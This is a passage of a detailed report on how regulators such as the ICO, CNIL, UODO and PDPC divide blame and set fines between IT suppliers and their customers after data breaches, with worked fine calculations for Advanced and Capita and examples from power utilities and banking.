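The GDPR requires a supplier to warn its customer once it becomes aware of a breach. This duty is of little use when the supplier has lost track of its copies of the data. Mobius said it learned of the copy from Deezer, its customer. It then contested its responsibility before accepting it, which, according to PPC Land, made it harder for Deezer to notify the CNIL properly. Deezer confirmed the source of the leak on 31 January 2023, almost 12 weeks after its first report.

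The GDPR requires only the customer, not the supplier, to notify the regulator of a breach. After the attack on Advanced, the ICO contacted the company on 5 August 2022 because of widespread media reports of disruption to the NHS. Advanced replied that day and also notified all the customers that might be affected, one day after it found signs of the attack. This gap in the rules probably did little harm in this case, because an outage that disrupts NHS 111, the national health advice line, is hard to miss.

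A theft that disrupts nothing can go unnoticed for much longer. Orrick reports that a Dedalus employee raised security concerns in March 2020. In November, ANSSI warned a laboratory that its clients' data appeared to be for sale on the dark web, and the laboratory immediately told Dedalus. The CNIL faulted Dedalus for not investigating these warnings enough. The CNIL says it learned of the leaked file from the media in February 2021. It then took steps to have the laboratories inform the people affected. By 4 March, it had obtained a court order requiring the main French internet providers to block the site that hosted the file.

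If Dedalus had been required to alert the CNIL in November, the regulator might have started about three months sooner. But the lack of such a requirement doesn't fully explain the delay, because the laboratory had its own duty to notify the CNIL once it knew of a breach, and ANSSI's warning may well have been enough to trigger that duty.

There is a reasonable case for leaving notification to the customer. A hospital knows its patients and can judge what a leak would mean for them, while its cloud host may not even know what the files contain. If both had to report, regulators would also hear about many breaches twice. But only the supplier can see how many customers one attack has hit, and each customer's report covers only part of it. The CNIL received 6,167 breach notifications in 2025, almost 10% more than the year before. Its president, Marie-Laure Denis, wrote in the CNIL's *Rapport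 annuel 2025* (2026) that breaches often involve suppliers. With that many reports, a regulator could take some time to notice that several have the same source.

None of the fines on Mobius, Dedalus and Advanced included a penalty for failing to tell customers, so suppliers cannot tell from these cases how quickly they must report to meet the "without undue delay" standard.

Newer cybersecurity laws close part of the gap. The EU's NIS2 Directive, which member states had to put into national law by October 2024, applies directly to cloud hosts, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, though it leaves out most small firms. Companies it covers must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. In finance, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January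 2025, requires the bank, not its technology supplier, to report major incidents. Separate arrangements apply to designated critical providers, which authorities supervise directly because a whole sector depends on them. The UK government introduced a bill in November 2025 to bring managed IT providers under a timetable similar to NIS2's, with the ICO as their regulator.

NIS2 reports go to cybersecurity authorities, which do not always have to pass them to the data protection regulator. The directive defines a significant incident by severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. An attack like the one on Advanced would clearly qualify, but a supplier that lost an old copy of customers' data from a test system, while its services kept running, could more easily persuade itself that it had nothing to report.

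## How regulators divide blame between supplier and customer

A customer can break the law by hiring a careless supplier or failing to supervise one, so a single breach can lead to two fines. The regulator sets each fine separately, judging each company by the legal duties of its role, and may find that both, either or neither fell short. Each fine also depends partly on the company's size, so the amounts are only a rough guide to who was more at fault.

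### Who paid

The supplier was fined more than its customer after attackers stole data on about 1.5 million patients of SingHealth, a public hospital group in Singapore, in 2018. The supplier, Integrated Health Information Systems (IHiS), ran the group's IT. Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC (2019), fined IHiS S$750,000 for inadequate security and SingHealth S$250,000 as the owner of the patient database. These were the largest fines the PDPC had imposed up to then.

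IHiS was responsible for the technical management of the database, according to the legal website Legal Wires. SingHealth's failing was that its employee in charge of security incidents relied too much on IHiS and did not follow up on what it reported. SingHealth's chairman accepted the decision in a statement on HealthXchange and said the group took responsibility "as the owner of the data".

In Italy, an attack that began at a supplier led to a fine for the customer too. In 2021, ransomware hit the systems of Lazio, the region around Rome. The technology news site ZeroUno reported that the attack started from the computer of someone working from home for LAZIOcrea, the region's IT company. In March 2024 the regulator, the Garante, issued separate decisions on the region, LAZIOcrea and a local health authority. It fined the region €120,000, partly for inadequate security, according to Omniavis'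 *Attacco hacker ai sistemi informatici della Regione Lazio*.

In a Polish case, the regulator fined the customer far more than the supplier. McDonald's Polska had hired a public relations company, 24/7 Communication, which also ran the scheduling software for restaurant staff. A badly configured server exposed a copy of the database to the public, including names, working hours, and national identity or passport numbers. The regulator, UODO, fined McDonald's PLN 16,932,657 (about €4 million) and 24/7 Communication PLN 183,858 (about €44,000), according to its *Both controller and processor are responsible for the protection of personal data* (2025).

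McDonald's paid 92 times as much as 24/7 Communication, the supplier whose server was at fault. Much of that gap probably reflects the size of the two companies. The EDPB's *Polish SA* (2025) breaks the fines down by type of failing. For failing to involve their data protection officers properly, McDonald's paid €403,892 and 24/7 Communication €11,200, a ratio of 36. For the main security failings they paid €3,231,143 and €22,400, a ratio of 144. If the failings over data protection officers were about equally serious, the ratio of 36 reflects company size, and UODO treated McDonald's security failings as roughly four times as serious as its supplier's. This estimate is crude, because McDonald's fine for security failings also covered duties that only controllers have.

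In the Advanced case, the ICO fined only the supplier. It considered Advanced's obligations only as a processor, and in its penalty notice it neither found that any of the 658 affected customers had broken the law nor cleared them.

The ICO sanctioned only the customer when it reprimanded London's Metropolitan Police in October 2026 over Auror, a platform on which retailers share shoplifting reports and CCTV footage. Officers and staff had used Auror from March 2023 to September 2024 without the force's approval, and had uploaded personal data on 179 people, three of them under 18. Muncaster (2026) describes no failure at the supplier, although the article's headline, *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak*, suggests one. The case is good evidence of what a customer must do before it uses a new tool, but it doesn't show how the ICO would divide blame if a supplier had also been careless.

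### What moves the blame

Regulators weigh a supplier's control over the affected system heavily against it. Advanced accepted that its health and care company was responsible for securing the systems the attacker entered and made the decisions about that infrastructure. IHiS managed the SingHealth database. In both cases, the customers could not have installed a patch or separated the networks.

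Control of the server does not explain the fines in Poland, though. Only 24/7 Communication could configure the server, and UODO attributed the breach to that configuration. But McDonald's had decided which data to put on it. To tell apart employees with the same name in work schedules, McDonald's had used national identity numbers, or passport numbers for people who had none. After the breach, it replaced them with internal identification numbers. If it had done so earlier, the supplier's mistake would have exposed much less.

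The company that chooses a tool can also be held responsible for the data of people it doesn't employ. Many of the exposed records concerned staff of McDonald's franchisees, which are separate businesses. UODO still treated McDonald's as a controller of the staff's data because McDonald's had created the scheduling module, decided what it did, selected the supplier and handled the contracts.

McDonald's also never verified that 24/7 Communication could keep data secure, and it didn't carry out the audits and inspections in their agreement. It could have had administrative access to the module but never asked for it. Neither company had analysed the risks. These omissions best explain why UODO was so much harder on McDonald's than the ICO was on Advanced's customers, although UODO investigated both supplier and customer, while the ICO published findings only on the supplier.

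Knowing about a weakness makes either party's position worse. Advanced's own risk ratings contributed to the finding that it was negligent, and SingHealth failed to act on information from IHiS. Not knowing is a poor excuse for a party that should have known. 24/7 Communication had not protected the scheduling module properly because it didn't consider the module its responsibility. UODO replied that legislation imposes the duty and no interpretation of the contract could remove it.

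A hospital that buys access to an AI model would be in a similar position to McDonald's. The hospital can't configure the provider's servers, but it decides which patient records to send and whether staff should remove names first.

### Advanced's customers and the missing login check

Advanced said it had delayed introducing multi-factor authentication partly because it expected customers to object. It also told the ICO that it could not enforce the measure without getting customers' approval and considering what they were able to use.

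The ICO rejected this argument because Advanced had no evidence from before the attack that its customers were reluctant. Even if they were, the ICO did not consider that an acceptable reason to leave out such a basic measure or to fail to advise customers to adopt it. The point about advice rests on Article 28(3)(f) of the GDPR, which requires a processor to help its customer meet the customer's own security duties. A supplier must therefore at least recommend such a measure, even if it expects the customer to refuse.

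Advanced had another possible defence because its standard contract required customers to take appropriate security measures too. The ICO noted the clause but did not think it reduced Advanced's responsibility. Article 32 places a duty on each party, so a customer's duty to choose good passwords, for example, does not replace the supplier's duty to protect its own servers. The law firm Slaughter and May drew the same lesson and wrote that the argument about customers' reticence "seemed to cut very little ice with the ICO".

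Advanced has some grounds to argue that this is unfair to a supplier that can't impose a setting on its customers. If it had switched on the extra check overnight, cleaners and contract staff without company devices might have been unable to open a care plan. A supplier that insists on an unpopular setting may also lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

The competition argument is weaker once regulators fine suppliers for giving in to customers, because a supplier can then tell a reluctant customer that every competitor faces the same risk of a fine. Advanced's bigger problem was that the attacker could get from Staffplan into its entire health and care environment. A customer that declined the extra check therefore put other customers' patients at risk as well as its own, and those other customers had no say. Only Advanced could see the whole arrangement, and it could have required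 the check in new contracts or isolated the customers that refused it.

In the Advanced decision, the ICO did not have to consider a supplier that had recommended multi-factor authentication in writing, received a written refusal from the customer, and kept that customer's system separate from the others. If an attacker then stole only that customer's data, the supplier's Article 32 duty would still apply, but it would be much harder to call the supplier negligent, and the customer would have to explain its refusal. A large fine on the supplier in that case would be unfair, and nothing in the decision requires one.

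### What a customer has to check

Before signing a contract, a customer has a duty to check whether the supplier offers the guarantees that Article 28 requires, and for that it needs some evidence about the supplier's security. McDonald's relied on its earlier experience of 24/7 Communication in public relations, which was little evidence of how the company ran a server. It also did not involve its data protection officer in the choice. UODO fined McDonald's PLN 1,632,063 for failing to verify the supplier. That penalty alone was almost nine times the supplier's total fine.

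A regulator can fine a customer for faulty contract paperwork alone. Lazio had used an outside company for its regional health call centre since 1999 without formally appointing it as a processor. In January 2021 the Garante fined the region €75,000 for this and for failing to show that it complied, according to Bird & Bird's *No GDPR mandatory controller-to-processor provisions in a vendor contract*. The region has since been careful even in small matters. Regione Lazio's *Attuazione R.R. 30 aprile 2014, n. 11* (2026) formally appoints LAZIOcrea, the region's own IT company, to handle library users' data.

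The customer has to keep supervising the supplier during the contract, including its use of sub-processors. A right to audit that the customer never uses does little to help it and may even hurt it, because it shows that the customer knew what it should have been doing. 24/7 Communication had brought in another company without the contract that Article 28 requires, and signed one only after the breach, while UODO was investigating. A customer that had asked for a list of sub-processors and their contracts could have found this gap quickly.

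Most customers can't inspect a supplier's servers. A small care provider has neither the staff nor the bargaining power to audit a company like Advanced, and 658 separate audits would be wasteful. Customers can rely on certificates instead, but they have to ask what the certificates cover. Advanced's Cyber Essentials Plus certificate did not cover the environment that stored patients' records, so a customer that asked only whether the company was certified could have received a true but misleading answer.

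The Auror case extends the duty to tools that are used without being bought. According to *Free to use, never approved* (Heaton, 2026), police accounts on the platform were free, and retailers had encouraged officers to join to get CCTV footage. The force had created about 500 accounts, 375 of them active, before it assessed the risks. It relied on policy reminders and training to stop staff using unapproved tools, but had never tested whether these worked. Two internal incident reports revealed the problem. By January 2026 the force had completed an assessment, agreed a contract and brought the platform back.

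But the ICO issued a reprimand and an enforcement notice. According to Muncaster, one of the ICO's four findings was that the force still lacked measures to ensure staff used only approved technologies. Fixing the arrangement with one supplier was not enough, because staff could do the same with the next free tool, which might well be a chatbot.

Some duties, such as notifying the people affected, stay with the customer whoever caused the breach. McDonald's told its former employees about the leak only through two paid press announcements. UODO did not regard these as direct communication and issued a reprimand. A customer needs to be able to reach the people whose data it has handed over, including employees who left years ago.

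### What contracts can still shift

Although a contract can't remove either party's duties under the GDPR, it can settle who bears much of the cost when something goes wrong. It usually does so through a liability cap, which limits how much one party can claim from the other, and an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other party's loss.

UK suppliers used to negotiate contracts believing they were unlikely to be fined. According to Air and Read (2024), in *ICO's first fine against a data processor*, the first UK fines after 2018 went to controllers, even where a software supplier seemed to have caused the breach. The two DAC Beachcroft lawyers wrote after the provisional decision against Advanced that regular fines on processors would probably lead to more detailed clauses on each party's acts and omissions. They also expected suppliers to look harder at their sub-processors, and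 NHS IT suppliers to reconsider their standard position on liability.

Passing on the fine itself is difficult because English courts may refuse, on public policy grounds, to let a company recover a penalty for its own wrongdoing. In 2010 the Court of Appeal stopped the supermarket chain Safeway from recovering a competition penalty from former directors and employees. Courts could refuse to enforce an indemnity for data protection fines on the same grounds, especially if the fined company was itself negligent. Article 32 fines punish a company for its own security failings, so an indemnity from the other party may be worth less than it appears.

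Other losses are easier to shift than fines and can be much larger. Advanced put the cost of responding to the attack and restoring its systems at more than £21 million, almost seven times its fine. Its customers also had costs, such as staff time spent on paper records. Whether customers can recover such costs from a supplier depends mainly on the contract, and a low liability cap could leave a hospital with most of the losses from a breach it did nothing to cause.

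A liability cap in the contract between a hospital and its supplier does not limit what a patient can claim under Article 82, because the patient is not a party to that contract. The cap may matter afterwards, when the hospital and the supplier divide the cost. Suppose a court awards a group of patients £500,000 and finds the supplier 80% responsible and the hospital 20%. The patients can collect the whole sum from the hospital, which can then claim £400,000 from the supplier. If a cap of £250,000 applies to that claim, the hospital recovers only £250,000 and bears half the compensation, although it was only 20% responsible.

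The cap may not apply, depending on its wording and possibly on whether a contract can limit the right of recovery in Article 82(5) at all. A hospital would be wise to exclude such claims from the cap and to check that the supplier has enough insurance to pay them. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the patients can still claim compensation from the hospital.

The ICO's penalty notice against Advanced would help patients who sue the company, because it gives a detailed account of the company's failings, but they would still have to prove that they suffered damage. Suing one of Advanced's customers would be harder, because the ICO made no finding on what the customers had done.

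### Suppliers to public bodies

The ICO rarely fines public bodies, and Air and Read asked whether this was why it pursued Advanced instead of the NHS. If so, a company would run a greater risk of a fine by selling software to a hospital trust than by selling it to a private clinic.

John Edwards introduced the policy in June 2022, when he was Information Commissioner. He reasoned that a fine on a public body comes out of the budget for services rather than hurting shareholders or directors, so it may punish the people the breach harmed. The ICO would rely more on reprimands and orders, and keep fines for the worst cases. In October 2024, for example, it fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 for accidentally publishing details of its entire workforce, and said the fine would have been £5.6 million without the policy.

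Decisions from the second half of 2026 show that a public body can avoid a fine despite significant security failings. *ICO Reprimands Criminal Records Office After 2023 Breach* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in August the ICO reprimanded ACRO, a police unit that manages criminal records, rather than fining it for failings in patching and security monitoring that led to a breach. Poor patching was also one of the failings for which Advanced paid more than £3 million. But the ACRO breach was smaller. It potentially exposed data on up to ten thousand people, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*, whereas the attacker took data on almost eight times as many from Advanced and interrupted health services across the country.

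The same month, the Metropolitan Police received a reprimand and an enforcement notice over two other cases. In one, an officer gave an alleged stalker documents that revealed the victim's new address, according to Police Professional's *ICO orders MPS to improve data protection after serious disclosure breaches* (2026). In November, the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) described a system whose uncorrected errors could cause people to be wrongly detained for extra checks. A private company responsible for either failing could reasonably have feared a fine.

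Poland has written a similar preference into law by capping fines on public bodies at PLN 100,000, according to Grant Thornton (2026). UODO penalised both sides for a transfer of citizens' data to the state postal company before the 2020 presidential election. The law firm KG Legal reports that the minister who disclosed the data was fined PLN 100,000 and the postal company PLN 27 million. The company had relied on a decision by the Prime Minister, and a Warsaw court overturned its fine in March 2026 because that decision was presumed valid at the time, according to UODO's *The Voivodeship Administrative Court in Warsaw overturns the Personal Data Protection Office's decision* (2026). The postal company was not a supplier in this report's sense, but the case shows how a limit on one party's fine can leave most of the punishment with the other.

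The objection is weaker as an explanation of Advanced's fine. The ICO based the fine on Advanced's own failings and its group's turnover, and added nothing for customers it had spared. Advanced controlled the systems, knew about several of the problems and had a solution ready for one of them. Even a regulator willing to fine hospitals would have had little reason to fine them instead. Air and Read suggested that a fine involving a private customer and a private supplier would be a better test. The ICO has since fined two Capita companies over data they held partly for private pension schemes, so its interest in suppliers is not limited to those serving the public sector.

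The policy could still influence which cases the ICO investigates. A long investigation is easier to justify if it may end in a large fine, and after a breach at an NHS supplier, only the supplier is likely to receive one. Hospitals may then have less reason to check their suppliers carefully. Suppliers may also raise their prices to cover the risk, in which case the public would pay part of the fine after all, through the NHS's software bills.

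## How a supplier's fine is calculated

The ICO fined Advanced £3.07 million and two Capita companies a total of £14 million. In both penalty notices, it published how it calculated the final sum from the legal maximum. The next fine is still hard to predict, because at most steps the ICO picks a percentage from a wide range and rarely explains why it did not pick one 10 points higher or lower.

### The legal maximum and the group's turnover

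For weak security, a processor faces the lower UK maximum fine of £8.7 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is greater. A controller can face the higher maximum of £17.5 million or 4%, because it may also have broken the basic principle of keeping personal data secure. According to the ICO's fining guidance, the percentages matter only for large companies. The 2% figure exceeds the fixed sum when turnover is above £435 million, and the 4% figure does so above £437.5 million.

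The relevant turnover is that of the whole group, or "undertaking", a term borrowed from competition law. A subsidiary is part of its parent's undertaking if the parent has decisive influence over it. Where the parent owns all or nearly all the voting shares, the ICO presumes this influence unless the parent proves otherwise.

Advanced argued that the undertaking should be only its health and care company, which the attack had hit. The ICO disagreed and used the accounts of the ultimate parent, Aston Midco in Jersey, which showed a turnover of £323.8 million. Two per cent of that is about £6.5 million, so the fixed maximum of £8.7 million applied, as it would have for the subsidiary alone. The group's turnover still affected the fine, because the ICO later adjusted it for size.

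The rule made a bigger difference to Capita's pensions company. A company with turnover below £435 million would normally face a maximum fine of £8.7 million, but Capita's group turnover of £2,421.6 million raised the pensions company's maximum to £48.4 million. The ICO also considered it reasonable to make the parent jointly liable for the subsidiary's fine. Putting the riskiest contracts into a small company therefore does little to limit a group's exposure.

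### The five steps

The ICO first rates the seriousness of the infringement as a percentage of the legal maximum. According to JD Supra, the range is 0–10% for lower seriousness, 10–20% for medium and 20–100% for high. The ICO considers the nature and length of the infringement, the harm or potential harm, the type of data, and whether the company acted negligently or deliberately.

The second step adjusts the fine for the supplier's size. Groups above the turnover thresholds get no reduction, because their maximum fine already depends on turnover. For smaller groups with a turnover of up to £2 million, the guidance suggests reducing the amount from the first step to between 0.2% and 0.4% of its value. The starting point for a supplier of that size with the same seriousness rating as Advanced would be no more than about £23,000, although the ICO may depart from these ranges.

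In the third step, the ICO multiplies the maximum by these two percentages to get the starting point. It then adjusts that figure for aggravating and mitigating factors. Next, it checks that the result is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and below the legal maximum. It applies any settlement discount after this check.

| Stage | Advanced | Capita plc | Capita's pensions company |
|---|---|---|---|
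| Role | Processor | Controller | Processor |
| Legal maximum | £8,700,000 | £96,864,000 | £48,432,000 |
| Seriousness | 65% | 40% | 65% |
| Adjustment for size | 80% | None | None |
| Starting point | £4,524,000 | £38,745,600 | £31,480,800 |
| Aggravating and mitigating factors | −15% | −20% and +5% | −20% |
| Result | £3,845,400 | £32,933,760 | £25,184,640 |
| After the proportionality check | £3,845,400 | £11,500,000 | £8,800,000 |
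| After settlement | £3,076,320 | £8,000,000 | £6,000,000 |

### How Advanced halved its proposed fine

In its August 2024 notice of intent, the ICO proposed fining Advanced £6.09 million, which was 70% of the maximum, with no reduction for size or mitigation. Advanced objected to the percentage and to the lack of a reduction for either factor, and the ICO changed its position on all three points.

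The ICO lowered the seriousness rating to 65% because there was no evidence of actual harm to individuals, the number of people affected had fallen slightly, and almost half of them had lost no special category data. It also took into account that two of Advanced's products already had multi-factor authentication.

The adjustment for size was more contentious. For a group with Advanced's turnover, the guidance gives a range of 50% to 100%. Advanced read this as a sliding scale, calculated its own figure as 71%, and called the ICO's initial decision to make no reduction manifestly unfair. The ICO replied that an adjustment was not automatic and that the ranges were only indicative. It then settled on 80%, partly because the failings concerned only the health and care environment, not Advanced's whole network. Using 71% instead would have cut the final fine by about £346,000.

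The ICO also reduced Advanced's fine by 15% because the company had limited the damage and reported the attack to the NCSC and the National Crime Agency. For example, Advanced had found ways to give customers their records during the outage and had written template letters for customers to send to the people affected. The ICO gave no credit for ordinary cooperation with its investigation, because the law requires it. It also did not increase the fine at this step for Advanced's high degree of responsibility, which it had already counted under seriousness.

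These changes brought the fine down to about £3.85 million. The 20% settlement discount then saved Advanced another £769,080.

### The two Capita fines

Capita plc and its pensions subsidiary had the same security measures and failings, but the ICO used a 4% maximum for the parent and 2% for the subsidiary. Capita called this a "perverse outcome" and argued for 2% for both, which would have halved the parent's starting point. The ICO replied that the statute clearly sets two maximums, and that a controller deserves the higher one because it decides why and how to use the data.

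That reading of the law is sound, but it had the odd result that the parent was fined more than the subsidiary, whose failings exposed data on almost 27 times as many people. The parent's lower seriousness rating only partly offset its higher maximum fine. An ordinary supplier benefits from the rule because it faces the lower maximum for weak security as long as it acts only as a processor.

The subsidiary's 65% rating reflected the number of people affected, the sensitivity of pension records and the breach's effect on 325 pension customers. The ICO also considered the subsidiary's role as a supplier. In a sample of its contracts, the company had promised to maintain appropriate security, but it had not done so. A contractual promise about security can therefore make a supplier's infringement look more serious.

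The ICO reduced both companies' fines by 20% for mitigation, up from 10% for the parent in the notice of intent. Capita had offered people 12 months of credit monitoring, hired a firm to watch the dark web for their data, and contacted the NCSC and other regulators. It had also admitted liability, though the ICO wrote that an admission before the notice of intent would probably have earned a larger reduction. Capita also asked for credit for reporting the breach quickly, about 14 hours after the ransomware was launched. The ICO refused because controllers must report without undue delay anyway. The ICO added 5% to the parent's fine because the parent's security decisions affected the whole group.

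At this point the two fines came to £58.1 million, or 2.4% of the group's turnover.

### Double punishment and the 65% cut

Capita argued that the ICO should impose only one fine because two for the same events would be "double punishment". It also warned that fining every Capita company whose data the attacker took could have brought the total to 12% of turnover. The ICO rejected the second argument because Article 83(3) limits the combined fine for linked processing to the maximum for the most serious infringement, which in this case was 4% of turnover.

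On the first point, the ICO maintained that each company had broken its own duties and could receive its own fine. But it accepted that the same group would pay both fines for failings that arose from essentially the same facts, and that the full amounts would be disproportionate. It reduced each fine by about 65%, which brought the total to £20.3 million.

The ICO had other reasons for the cut. Capita said its margins were very small, and its turnover had fallen by about 14% in 2024. But it had also moved from a loss of £180.6 million in 2023 to a profit of £80.4 million, and it had an unused credit facility of £250 million. The ICO also considered Capita's admission of liability and the ICO's own duty to take economic growth into account. It gave little weight to Capita's warning that fines would make outsourcing more expensive. It also refused to extend its lenient policy on public bodies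 to a commercial company with shareholders, even one that does a lot of public work.

This step removed £37.8 million, but the ICO did not say how much of the cut each reason accounted for. Double punishment can't explain all of it, because Capita would still have owed £32.9 million if the ICO had simply dropped the smaller fine. At least £12.6 million of the cut must therefore have come from Capita's finances, its admission and the growth duty. Another supplier would need to know the split to estimate its own fine, whether it had two companies at fault or had low margins and only one company at fault.

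The ICO counted Capita's admission as a mitigating factor, then again in the 65% cut and in the settlement. Advanced acknowledged the ICO's decision, but the ICO deliberately left Advanced's settlement out of the mitigating factors because the company received a separate discount for it. Capita's admissions were fuller, which may justify some extra credit, but counting them three times seems generous.

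Capita also got a larger settlement discount than Advanced. Its fine fell from £20.3 million to £14 million, a discount of about 31% (the ICO did not state a percentage), while Advanced got 20%. Both companies settled after receiving a notice of intent and responding to it in writing. Under the draft rules the ICO published for consultation the same month, a company that settles at that late stage could get at most 20%, so Capita would have paid at least £2.2 million more.

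### Fines per person and as a share of turnover

Advanced's fine works out at almost £39 for each person whose data the attacker took. The figure is about £1.05 for Capita's pensions company and about £37 for Capita plc.

The two Swedish suppliers paid much less. IMY fined Sportadmin SEK 6 million (about €566,000 by the EDPB's conversion) for a breach that IMY says affected 2,126,075 people, or about 27 euro cents per person. Miljödata's fine was SEK 1.8 million for a breach that, according to Rijo, affected about 2.2 million people, which is about 8 cents per person at the same exchange rate. Advanced paid more than 500 times as much per person as Miljödata.

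Counting stolen records leaves out the outage, which disrupted health services, so the count doesn't show that the ICO considered Advanced's failings 500 times worse. These regulators also don't multiply a fixed amount by the number of victims. That number affects the seriousness rating, which can't go above 100%, so a breach ten times as large doesn't lead to a fine ten times as large.

Complaints are no better a guide. The ICO received none about Advanced and at least 93 about Capita, which also faced a group claim by 3,973 people. When IMY opened its investigation into Miljödata, it had received about 70 complaints and more than 500 breach reports from organisations that named the company as their processor.

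The British fines fall in a narrower range when measured as a share of turnover. Advanced paid 0.95% of its group's turnover and Capita paid 0.58%. Without the 65% cut, but with the same settlement discount, Capita would have paid about 1.7%. Even turnover is a rough measure of a fine's effect on a company, because profit margins vary so much. Capita's £14 million fine was 28% of its adjusted pre-tax profit for 2024.

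The gap between the Swedish fines is harder to explain, since the same regulator applied the same article to breaches of similar size. Sportadmin's records were mostly about children, whose data IMY considered especially worthy of protection, and Sportadmin had long known of some weaknesses. The companies' turnovers may also have affected the fines.

### The EU method and two court rulings

The EU's national regulators follow guidelines that the EDPB finalised in 2023. The British method closely resembles them. Both use the same three bands for seriousness, reduce the starting point for smaller companies, and end with a check on proportionality. The fixed maximums in the EU are €10 million and €20 million. For a group of Advanced's size, the suggested adjustment is 40% to 100%, so the EU range starts slightly lower than the British one. The EU method has no step for settlement, which depends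 on national law.

*Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) concerned a fine of more than €14 million that the Berlin regulator had imposed on a property company for keeping tenants' data longer than necessary. The CJEU ruled that a regulator can fine a company only if the company infringed the GDPR intentionally or negligently. Negligence is fairly easy to show, because the regulator only has to establish that the company could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it realised it was breaking the law. The regulator doesn't have to identify the employee responsible or prove that managers knew.

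Although the case concerned a controller, the rules on fines in Article 83 also cover processors. Mobius blamed three employees for copying Deezer's data without its knowledge, but the ruling would probably not have helped it, because a company answers for people who act in the course of its business. The ruling could protect a supplier that was breached through a flaw nobody had yet discovered. Advanced and Capita were in a much weaker position, since the ICO found both negligent over problems they had known about.

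In *ILVA* (2025), the CJEU ruled that the turnover of a company's whole group determines the maximum fine. It also allowed the group's economic strength to influence the actual fine, so that the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive. ILVA, a Danish furniture chain within a larger retail group, had kept data on former customers for too long. In Denmark, where courts impose these fines, the prosecutor had asked for DKK 1.5 million based on the group's turnover, but the trial court had considered only ILVA's own turnover and imposed DKK 100,000.

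*ILVA* doesn't require a fine to rise in line with the group's turnover. A court still has to consider the seriousness of the infringement and the other factors in Article 83, so a minor failing at a small subsidiary can lead to a small fine. Neither ruling binds British courts, but the ICO cites *Deutsche Wohnen* in its guidance on the meaning of an undertaking, and it took the same position on group turnover in the Advanced and Capita cases.

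### Could a supplier have predicted these fines?

The ICO fined Advanced 51% of the amount in its notice of intent. It fined Capita 31% of the £45 million it had first proposed (£25 million for the parent and £20 million for the subsidiary). A notice of intent is provisional, so some reduction is a sign that the ICO listens to suppliers. But if the companies had set aside the proposed amounts, Advanced would have set aside £3 million too much and Capita £31 million too much.

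The published ranges don't narrow things down much. Even if Advanced had known that the ICO would rate its infringement as highly serious, the rating could have been 20% to 100% and the adjustment for size 50% to 100%, giving a starting point anywhere from £870,000 to £8.7 million. The ranges were an even worse guide in Capita's case. The lowest rating in the high band would have given the pensions company a starting point of £9.7 million, but the ICO reduced its fine to £8.8 million even before settlement.

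The ICO defends this flexibility in *Calculation of the appropriate amount of the fine*, its response to comments on the draft guidance. It wrote that the method is "not intended to be mechanistic" and involves judgement about each case. This approach is justified because Article 83 requires a fine to be proportionate in each case, and a fixed tariff would let a company compare the price of a breach with the cost of preventing one.

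The ICO's flexibility in setting fines doesn't excuse treating similar arguments differently. In Advanced's case, it compared the proposed fine with those on British Airways (£20 million), Marriott (£18.4 million) and Interserve (£4.4 million), and concluded that it was proportionate. When Capita relied on the British Airways and Marriott fines seven months later, the ICO declined to make a comparison, saying that each case was different and that both fines had included concessions for the pandemic. Those concessions are a reason to adjust the comparison, and they applied just as much when the ICO compared the same two fines with Advanced's.

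The ICO gave both processors a seriousness rating of 65%, then took off 15% or 20% for mitigation. Before the proportionality check and settlement, each faced just over half of its maximum fine, after any adjustment for size. A supplier with similarly basic failings and a lot of sensitive data could use that figure as a starting estimate, though two cases are a small sample. It should not count on a proportionality cut like Capita's unless it can show similar circumstances. The ICO reduces a fine for financial hardship only if objective evidence shows that paying would irretrievably jeopardise the company's viability, and it may fine a company even if that makes it insolvent.

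The tribunal could have resolved some open questions on appeal, such as whether the adjustment for size is a sliding scale and whether a parent and subsidiary with identical failings should face different maximums. But both companies had strong reasons to settle. Capita's settlement discount was worth £6.3 million, and it also avoided legal costs. The ICO's draft settlement scheme would make discounts easier to predict, but it would not help suppliers predict the result of the proportionality check, the step that reduced Capita's fine the most.

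## From fining infrastructure operators to supervising their suppliers

The ICO and the CNIL can fine a processor whatever industry its customers work in. Regulators of power grids and banks usually can't fine a technology supplier, because their authority covers the companies they license or register, and a supplier often needs no licence. So when a supplier fails, these regulators look for what the operator (the company that runs the infrastructure) did wrong. Several laws now let authorities supervise some suppliers directly and inspect them before anything goes wrong.

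### A utility fined after its contractor's leak

In 2016, a contractor to an American power utility copied data about the utility's network onto its own systems without permission. Anyone on the internet could then read some of the data, for nearly three months according to E&E News' *Grid regulator hits utility with record $10M fine* (2019). In February 2018 the utility agreed to pay $2.7 million in a settlement with the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces security standards for the grid. NERC kept the utility's name secret, but E&E News identified it through several sources as Pacific Gas and Electric.

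The utility had reported two violations itself, according to Morgan Lewis' *Data exposure by vendor leads to $2.7 million NERC penalty for utility*. The law firm says penalties above $1 million are rare under these standards and typically follow disturbances in which customers lose power. No such disturbance is known to have happened here, so NERC evidently took the leak seriously.

NERC could not fine the contractor because, under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, its standards bind only the users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid. Mobius did something very similar with Deezer's data, but the CNIL could fine it directly because the GDPR places duties on processors. The American contractor may have had duties to the utility under their contract, but it had no comparable duty to NERC.

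### TSB and the supplier that the regulators could not fine

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, used to rent its main IT systems from its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell took it over, TSB decided to move to a new version of Sabadell's platform. Two Sabadell subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, were to build and run it. TSB moved its customers in April 2018, mostly in one go, and many then could not use its app or website.

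TSB's two regulators both fined it in December 2022. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how banks treat customers, fined it £29.75 million (*Final Notice*, 2022). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, fined it £18.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2022). The fines totalled £48.65 million. According to the Bank of England, they would have totalled £69.5 million without a 30% discount for settling.

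Much of the PRA's account concerns work that SABIS did or should have done. The new platform ran in two data centres at once so that one could continue if the other failed. TSB had planned to test both together. In the last weeks before the move, SABIS proposed testing only one, and TSB agreed without documenting the decision or escalating it. After the move, configuration errors in the paired centres caused customers' sessions to fail. Testing both might have revealed some of those errors before the move.

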